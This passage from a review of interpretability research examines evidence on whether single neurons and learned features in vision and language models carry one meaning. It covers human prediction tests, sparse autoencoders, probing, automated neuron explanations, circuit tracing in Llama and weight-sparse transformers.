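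In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above.

The reversal depends on the method of correction. Suppose people can answer a fraction e of trials by elimination and guess on the rest, so that the control score is 0.5 + e/2. Then e is 20% for ResNet-50 and about 7% for ViT-B/32. If the strong examples let people answer a fraction r of trials, independently of elimination, the original scores imply that r is 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. Even with simple subtraction, ViT-B/32's lead of about three points has a standard error of nearly two points, counting only the uncertainty from the limited number of trials. The control therefore shows that the original ranking is unreliable, but it is weak evidence for the opposite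 ranking.

The automated score has the same weakness. If the high examples are uninformative, s(h, H) and s(l, H) are about equal, and the expression in square brackets reduces to s(l, L) − s(h, L). This is positive whenever the low image looks more like the low examples than the high image does, so the program can also succeed by elimination. Its close match with human scores therefore doesn't show that either score measures knowledge of what excites a neuron.

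However, elimination can't fully explain the results, because participants who saw one strong photograph and had no weak ones to eliminate with still scored 73%.

### Where a feature responds, and what it is

Colin and colleagues designed two tests for their main study. In both, participants saw an artificial image that excites a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing which parts of those photographs matter. In one test, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. Neither test asked them to choose between two images. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

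The features came from six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, meaning they learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All the models except ViT-S are similar in size.

| Model | Training | Location score (0–100) | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
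|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the feature's top image regions, as computed by a separate copy of CLIP. Unrelated descriptions score 0.19, and the actual descriptions score from 0.13 to 0.35. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

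All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on location, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which scored lowest on location and agreement, so confidence about a feature's meaning is poor evidence of understanding it.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The comparison may also favour supervised models, because all the test images came from ImageNet and training on labels encourages a network to build features around named categories.

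The location score is meant to put every feature on the same scale. It uses p, the share of the heatmap with values no higher than the value at the click, and m, the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is 0.5p/m if p is below m and 0.5 + 0.5(p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise, so a click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5. But a random click scores 0.75 − m/2 on average. That is 0.5 if half of the heatmap lies below its average value, and only 0.35 if 80% does, as happens when a feature responds in one small spot. People don't click at random, though, and someone who always clicked on the main object could score well without understanding the feature.

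Models whose features responded in smaller areas of an image nevertheless scored higher. Across the six models, this concentration correlated at 0.91 with the location score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Scores were also higher for models that matched people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one set of these judgements, but 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant on a second. Matching people's judgements of fine visual similarity did not predict the scores, nor did attending to the same parts of an image as people.

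Colin and colleagues also found no significant relation between interpretability and performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping parts into objects. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing images into regions was −0.77, so the results don't rule out a substantial trade-off between capability and interpretability.

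### Features that are not neurons

The table gives no direct evidence about single neurons, because every feature in it came from a sparse autoencoder. Colin and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each model, using the final output of the image network. Each autoencoder learned ten times as many directions as that output has coordinates (7,680 directions for all models except ViT-S) and represented each image patch with 38 of them. The researchers tested only features that mattered for classifying an ImageNet photograph and were active on no more than 10% of patches.

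This choice avoids neurons with several meanings, but it assumes that the model's concepts are fixed directions, that only a few are active at once, and that the autoencoder has found them. The evidence for the last assumption is mixed. The autoencoders accounted for 71% to 90% of the variance in the activations. The team also trained a second autoencoder from a different random start. It had reasonably close counterparts for 84% of DINOv2's features but only 50% of CLIP's. Using only the features with counterparts changed each model's location score by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than the others. The ranking of the two groups therefore doesn't depend on the unstable features, although a low score could still partly reflect a poor autoencoder.

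### Scoring several meanings by machine

Other researchers have continued to study single neurons, using a program to look for several meanings in the images that activate each neuron most strongly. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) crop these images to the relevant parts and use CLIP to turn each into a list of numbers. Averaging the lists, typically over 30 images, gives a single point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. A researcher can then search a network's neurons by typing a word.

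The average works well for a neuron with one meaning, but for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, it lies between the two and may be closest to the label for something else. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also propose separate scores for how clear a neuron's meaning is, how polysemantic it is and how much it duplicates other neurons.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, sort the 50 image patches that most activate each neuron into two to five clusters. Their index multiplies three scores, which measure how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the images' class labels, and how clearly CLIP can name each one. They first compare each score with randomised data, so a score of 0.5 means chance, and chance on all three gives an index of 0.125.

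In ResNet-50, neurons in the last group of layers had a higher index than those in the group before. One neuron's top patches split 54% to 46% between column-like structures and foliage. Gupta and Kumar conclude that neurons become more polysemantic with depth. But neurons close to the output should have top patches that match class labels better, and patches from later layers cover more of the image, which makes them easier for CLIP to name. Both effects would raise the index even if later neurons had no more meanings than earlier ones.

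The index has other problems. The randomised data for the first score are rotated copies of the real data. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the clusters should be equally well separated in both, and the comparison as described can't show whether they arose by chance. The ranking of neurons based on 40 patches correlated at only about 0.42 with the ranking based on 50.

The results of an experiment on ten high-scoring neurons are also hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron has two meanings. Replacing a neuron's most active patch with another from the same cluster raised the neuron's activation, while replacing it with a patch from the other cluster lowered the activation significantly. Both clusters consist of the neuron's top patches, so either replacement should excite a neuron that responds to both kinds of thing.

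Some neurons in models that handle both images and text, such as CLIP, respond to the same concept in either form. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron in LLaVA 1.5 that responds both to the parts of a picture that show doughnuts and to words about them. They classified each of the model's 352,256 MLP neurons using the 50 samples, out of 23,000, that activated it most strongly.

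### Below the strongest activations

Nearly all of these tests use images from the extreme end of a neuron's range. In the 2023 study, the strongly activating test image ranked roughly 200th among ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme test images, keeping the same examples. Accuracy fell sharply when the test images came from the 99th percentile, around rank 12,800, and was close to chance when the examples were artificial. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Neurons that were easy to predict with the most extreme images were not reliably easy to predict with less extreme ones.

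This result is weaker evidence against neurons that stand for one narrow category than against those that stand for broader concepts. An ImageNet category has about 1,280 training photographs, so even if a neuron ranked every monarch butterfly first, the monarchs would end long before rank 12,800. People would then fail the harder test even though the neuron had a single clear meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues defend the test by noting that plots of 15 neurons' activations show one smooth hump, with no separate peak for a preferred category. But a category that makes up 0.1% of the images would hardly be visible in such a plot.

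The test is fairer for broader concepts. ImageNet's 100 or more dog breeds make up about a tenth of the collection, so images at the 95th percentile of a perfect dog neuron's activations would still show dogs. If many neurons cleanly detected categories that broad, accuracy should have fallen less.

People's success with the most strongly activating images shows that, for many neurons, these images have something visible in common. This shared feature does not have to be a concept with a name, and Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image. It may not be specific to neurons either, because Szegedy and colleagues had found that the top images for random directions also resemble one another. People would probably beat chance on those too, but neither Borowski and colleagues nor the 2023 study tested this. Repeating the test on random directions,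 at several levels of activation, would show how much of people's success depends on the neurons themselves.

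## Single neurons and learned features in language models, 2017 to 2026

Text has no outlines that a program can compare with a neuron's activity, and many of its properties, such as tone or grammatical number, can't be pointed to in a picture. Researchers therefore looked for meaningful neurons in language models by using classifiers, examining the sentences that activate a neuron most, and changing neurons to see what the model writes.

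### A neuron for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next byte (roughly, a character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's final state to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and noticed that one neuron stood out. A threshold on that neuron alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons.

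Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron's value while the model generated text. At 1, the model wrote positive reviews, and at −1, it wrote negative ones with an occasional positive sentence. They suggested that this value held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

The two accuracies don't support that conclusion, because the other 4,095 neurons might carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked by training new classifiers without the neuron (percentage of reviews classified correctly):

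| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. On the Stanford collection, Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen neurons (2.4% of the layer), and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Either the sentiment neuron or a small random sample of the layer is therefore nearly enough to classify sentiment.

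These classifiers show where the information is, but the model may use a different source for it when it generates text. The generation experiment is better evidence of what the model uses, although holding a neuron at an extreme value for a whole review shows only that the neuron can steer the output.

In later language models, a direction in activation space summarises sentiment better than a single neuron does. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that one such direction captures most of the sentiment across a range of models and tasks, and that intervening on it changes the models' behaviour.

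### A meaning that changed with the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily a set of top examples can mislead. BERT, a transformer that Google introduced in 2018, represents a sentence in its final layer as 768 numbers. The team searched four collections of text for the sentences that had the highest values for particular numbers.

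The sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events. In those from a collection of novels, characters took out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

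To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for single coordinates, 27 of 33 sets for random directions, and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, where similar sentences lie close together. The top sentences for any direction within a region therefore tend to resemble one another, as with AlexNet's images, but what they share differs from region to region.

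The experiment is weaker evidence about MLP neurons, because the 768 numbers are coordinates of the stream between layers. That stream has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to do better than random directions. The warning about relying on top examples from a single collection applies to any kind of neuron.

### Probing with one neuron or a few

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started from features instead of neurons. They used probes, simple classifiers that detect a feature from a model's activations, and limited each probe to at most k neurons from an MLP layer. If a probe with k = 1 succeeds, one neuron is enough to detect the feature. They probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They scored each probe by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision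 and R is recall.

The researchers looked in early layers for neurons that respond to compound terms such as "social security" but not to either word in other contexts. They found many that made this distinction almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Even the examples that activated a neuron most strongly depended on how much text they searched. In 10 billion tokens, 16 of one neuron's 20 strongest activations came from a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", which was not among its top examples in a smaller sample.

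Three such neurons together identified "social security" almost perfectly, because the unrelated phrases that activated one of them mostly did not activate the others. Suppose an early layer has to recognise 100,000 phrases, and each neuron responds to a random 1,000 of them. If three neurons respond to "social security", the expected number of other phrases that activate all three is about 0.1. This way of representing phrases works well because only one phrase of a given length can end at any one token, so two phrases of the same length never activate the same neurons at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues describe this finding as the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model.

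In the middle layers, by contrast, the team found neurons that responded to nearly every token in a particular context, such as French text, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. Fixing the French neuron at zero in the smallest model raised its average loss on French sequences by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 MLP neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smallest, so many more neurons could serve the same function.

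Gurnee and colleagues think these context neurons have a single meaning but stress that this is hard to prove. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many code neurons stop responding inside comments. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that a random sample would miss it. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 on the probe's test data, but fewer than half of its activations came from such titles. The rest came from section headings, which the test data underrepresented.

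Probes that need several neurons are also ambiguous. If detecting athletes takes five neurons, each might have many meanings, or each might respond to one sport. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to one sport, but most of them responded to anything about the sport, not just its players. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every feature. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capital letters, a larger model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so a probe for capital letters would need more neurons.

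### Descriptions written by another model

Probing requires a list of features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) avoided this requirement in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by having GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 text marked with a neuron's activations, and it wrote a short explanation. A model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and they scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

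More than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. A low score could mean that a neuron has several meanings, that its one meaning has no short description, or that GPT-4 failed to find that meaning. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so at least some of the low scores were due to GPT-4's failures.

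A high score is also limited evidence because it mostly reflects the neuron's strongest activations and doesn't measure what the neuron does for the model. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations in two stricter ways. The first test checked whether a neuron activates on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. The second intervened on the neuron to check whether the concept affects the model's output through it. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no such causal effect.

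### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, a better approach may be to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this with a second network, trained on a language model's activations. Let x be the list of activations for one token. The autoencoder first computes the strength of each of F features,

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of feature directions d_i, plus a constant list c:

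x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i.

Training adjusts the weights w_i, the offsets b_i, the directions d_i and the constants c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖.

As in Olshausen and Field's model of natural scenes, the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity, so only a few features are active for each token. Without the length ‖d_i‖ in the second term, training could shrink the penalty by making every f_i tiny and every d_i long.

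Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

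One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When the team fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The team could measure how often an active feature matched its description (precision), but had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature responded when its concept appeared (recall). The evidence for many image neurons had the same limitation.

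### Features compared with neurons

Templeton and colleagues tested whether their autoencoder features merely copied neurons, which would make an autoencoder unnecessary. They took a random subset of features from the smallest autoencoder and correlated each feature's activity with that of every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

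A feature could have a low correlation with a neuron because the neuron also responds to other features. If a neuron is either on or off and responds to m equally rare features that never occur together, its correlation with each is about 1/√m. With five features the correlation would be about 0.45, and it would take 12 to bring it below 0.3. Real activations vary in strength, which lowers correlations further, but the result still suggests that most of these features are spread over many neurons.

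The team then compared 100 features with 100 neurons, all chosen at random. Another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activations on new text. The explanations predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. The researchers also inspected 50 of each themselves and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

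The comparison shows whether neurons or features are easier to describe on average, at least in this model. It doesn't show that features better explain how the model performs a particular task. To judge that, researchers need to know how many neurons and how many features the task requires, and a random sample of neurons reveals little about the ones that matter to the task.

### Subject–verb agreement with 200 neurons

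Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using a simple grammatical task. After "The parents", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars" it should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The team used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. There were four types of sentence, each with 300 pairs for finding the relevant neurons and 40 for testing. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

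They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour. Let m be the score the model gives the correct verb minus the score it gives the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. Write m(M) for the intact model, m(∅) for the model with every candidate unit fixed at its average, m(C) for the model with only the circuit's units left free, and m(C̄) for the model with only the circuit's units fixed. Then

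faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Suppose a model favours the correct verb by 4 points when intact and by 1 point when every unit is held fixed. If freeing only the circuit raises the margin to 3.7, its faithfulness is (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.9. If fixing only the circuit lowers the margin to 1.3, its completeness is (1.3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. Measuring completeness helps detect spare copies outside the circuit. Such copies made the sentiment neuron look more important than it was.

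Earlier comparisons had found that circuits made of neurons were far larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute much of that gap to those studies treating MLP outputs, rather than MLP activations, as neurons. In Llama, each MLP layer computes 14,336 activations and then projects them onto the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. Each output is a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations, and the outputs, unlike the activations, have no privileged basis. Switching to the activations made neuron circuits about 100 times smaller at similar levels of faithfulness and completeness.

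The rest of the gap came from how the units were chosen. Testing every neuron separately would be too slow, so researchers estimate each one's influence from gradients. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value v′ on the sentence with the other subject to its value v on the original sentence. It then multiplies v − v′ by the average gradient of m over those steps. This took ten backward passes and can give noisy estimates.

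Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, a method that another group developed at the same time. For each sentence, RelP freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the curved part of each activation function at their current values. The model's answer is unchanged, but most of the computation is now linear, so a single gradient is enough:

influence = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v.

A neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums, so multiplying each sum by its gradient and adding the results counts their influence twice. If the sums are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but this calculation gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. RelP corrects for this by halving the gradients at each such product.

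With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. The team ran the final tests on the original model rather than the simplified one. Activations also had an advantage over outputs in two Gemma 2 models, where neurons came close to autoencoder features. Neurons are also more practical because they are part of the model itself, while an autoencoder leaves some of the model's activity unexplained.

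Two hundred is about 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons, and the number of different neurons could be even lower, because the team counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. This is compatible with the finding that Llama 3.1 8B needs roughly 6,900 neurons per layer for each token, because that figure is for whole tasks with all other neurons set to zero. In the 200-neuron circuit, the other neurons stay at their averages, so the circuit has to supply only what distinguishes singular from plural.

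### A neuron for saying a capital

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin without writing down the intermediate step. After excluding 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand, they traced 257 influential neurons for this question. Using descriptions written by another language model, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

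They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that matched their labels, but scaling the "state" group did not.

The most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group was number 8,079 in layer 23, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Across 50 questions, the team multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2. In most cases, changing this neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

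This is stronger evidence than a coherent set of top examples, because the neuron's description predicts how changing the neuron affects the answer. But all 50 questions were about state capitals, so the experiment doesn't test whether the neuron also matters for the capitals of countries or for text unrelated to capitals.

### Why a small circuit can contain neurons with several meanings

A circuit's size measures how many neurons a task needs, but it doesn't show whether those neurons are monosemantic, because they may also respond to things outside the task. A neuron that helps to distinguish "parent" from "parents" could also respond to chemical formulas, and a test made up of four types of sentence would not reveal it. Several labels in the Texas circuit fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes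 or responds to words ending in "un".

A group of neurons can be more selective than any neuron in it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove when this is possible for ReLU neurons. Each input to the layer can be treated as a point, and a ReLU neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary. A single neuron can therefore pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept's points from all the others. Several neurons that must be active together can enclose a region, so they can pick out the concept as long as the smallest convex region around its points contains no other points, even as limits.

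In a two-dimensional example, points for tigers form a cluster surrounded by a ring of points for other things. No straight line separates the cluster from the ring, so no single neuron can respond to tigers alone. The boundary lines of three neurons can form a triangle around the cluster. Each neuron is active for tigers and for a large part of the ring, but all three are active together only for tigers. Zhang and colleagues developed the theory for sparse autoencoder neurons, but the geometry is the same for any ReLU layer. Llama's gated neurons have more complicated boundaries.

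There is evidence that language models reuse neurons in groups like this. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, recorded MLP activations in a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each of many tokens, and approximated it by a product ZY. Each column of Z is a feature combining a few neurons, and Y, which has no negative entries, gives the strength of each feature for each token. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models' writing towards a concept better than publicly available autoencoder features did, and detected concepts about as well. The features for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each also had its own neurons that promoted one day or suppressed others. Each shared neuron takes part in seven features, so a circuit for "Monday" could be small even though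 many of its neurons don't stand for Monday.

A small number of neurons does not guarantee a simple explanation. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the 1,000 most influential neurons for the grammatical task, they needed roughly 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group neurons and better automatic descriptions.

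### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make a model's connections simpler from the start. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. A neuron with few input and output connections has less opportunity to mix unrelated signals. They also limited activations directly, so that about one in four was non-zero.

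To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it with every other unit fixed at its average value. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it. The circuit had nine connections in total and used two neurons in the first MLP layer. One was active for any opening quotation mark, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention component used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

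Another circuit averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text to measure how deeply lists were nested. From this description, the researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Few descriptions of single neurons have predicted errors on new inputs.

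The examples are favourable, since the team chose three circuits that looked simple and a researcher spent about a day on each. When they checked the quotation circuit's units on the full range of training text, some responded to exactly one thing but others did not.

At a fixed total size, making a model's weights sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In preliminary work, they also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations, hoping to explain existing models.

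A 2026 replication on short English sentences confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that those circuits can misrepresent the model. In one test, the search had to find units that produced "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, an arbitrary rule that the model was unlikely to have learned. About 30 units did this with more than 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about ten. Some units also responded to different things in the circuit than in the intact model.

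Holding most of a network's units at fixed values changes the inputs to the rest, so a search over many possible sets of units can find one that seems to work only because of that change. Suppose two units affect an answer by +5 and −5 and cancel out in the intact model. Fixing the second leaves a circuit in which the first appears to drive the answer. The replication fixed units at zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages, which may produce fewer misleading circuits of this kind. The replication's results count more against the search for circuits than against training with sparse weights.

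This problem probably affects Arora and colleagues' circuits less, because they ranked neurons by their influence in the intact model instead of searching for a set that gave the right answer. They also tested fixing only the circuit while the rest of the model ran normally. But to measure faithfulness, they fixed nearly all the MLP neurons at once, so a high score alone can't show that the remaining 200 play the same part in the intact model.

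## Whether different abilities use different neurons, 2025 and 2026

Even if most neurons stand for several concepts, a network might still use different neurons for different abilities, such as arithmetic and grammar. Neuropsychologists test for this kind of division in the brain by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability but spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse.

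If removing some neurons ruins a model's arithmetic, that is weak evidence on its own that they are specialized for arithmetic, because they might serve every ability. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a small set of critical neurons made models with 70 billion weights fail completely on every task tested. An experimenter who tested only arithmetic would have mistaken these for arithmetic neurons. Even if the model's grammar survives the removal, arithmetic may simply be easier to disrupt. Researchers can rule out that explanation if removing other neurons harms grammar and spares arithmetic.

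### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for such divisions in six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They chose 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20, covering arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each task consists of pairs of slightly different prompts that have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is".

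They used attribution patching to find the neurons that matter for a task. They ran the model on both prompts in each pair and recorded each MLP neuron's activation just before the answer. They then calculated the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, which measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would affect that preference. For each pair, they multiplied this gradient by the difference between the neuron's two activations, and they added up the products across the task to get the neuron's score. Arora and colleagues used the same product, but with gradients from a partly frozen model. The score estimates the effect of giving the neuron its activation from the other prompt. A neuron that distinguishes "keys" from "key" still scores near zero if changing it doesn't affect the choice of verb.

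For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks' sets, measured by intersection over union, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

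For sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9% means that two typical tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, so tasks in a domain are far from sharing one fixed set of neurons. Tasks in different domains share only about 6% of their top neurons, but random sets would share 0.1%.

### Swapping in the wrong values

Han and colleagues then tested whether one task's top neurons affect other tasks. While the model worked on a second task, they replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

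| Domain | Its neurons replaced: loss on its other tasks | Its neurons replaced: loss in other domains | Other domains' neurons replaced: loss on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most clearly separate from the rest. For social reasoning, the differences were not statistically significant.

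Much of this damage comes from what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the values from the alternative prompt act as evidence for the wrong answer. When they used averages instead in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 within formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. The model's performance therefore mostly doesn't depend on the information in these neurons.

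Fixing neurons at their average activation also gives better evidence that other domains are unaffected. A neuron that distinguishes singular from plural probably has the same activation for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16, so swapping one value for the other would change nothing even if arithmetic depended on that neuron. Fixing neurons at their averages removes all their variation, and scores on tasks in other domains still fell by only about 0.6 points.

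The separation is strongest among the most influential neurons. The top 5% of neurons for each task overlapped by 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Replacing that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

### Whether shared words explain the domains

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, since physical problems mention objects and social ones mention people. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. The model got both prompts right in 77% of language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of reasoning pairs, where guessing would give 25%, because it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts. Overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as high without the language tasks. The three reasoning domains separated clearly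 only in the models that could do the reasoning. But GPT-2 is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of those models and probably represents meanings less well too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning ability.

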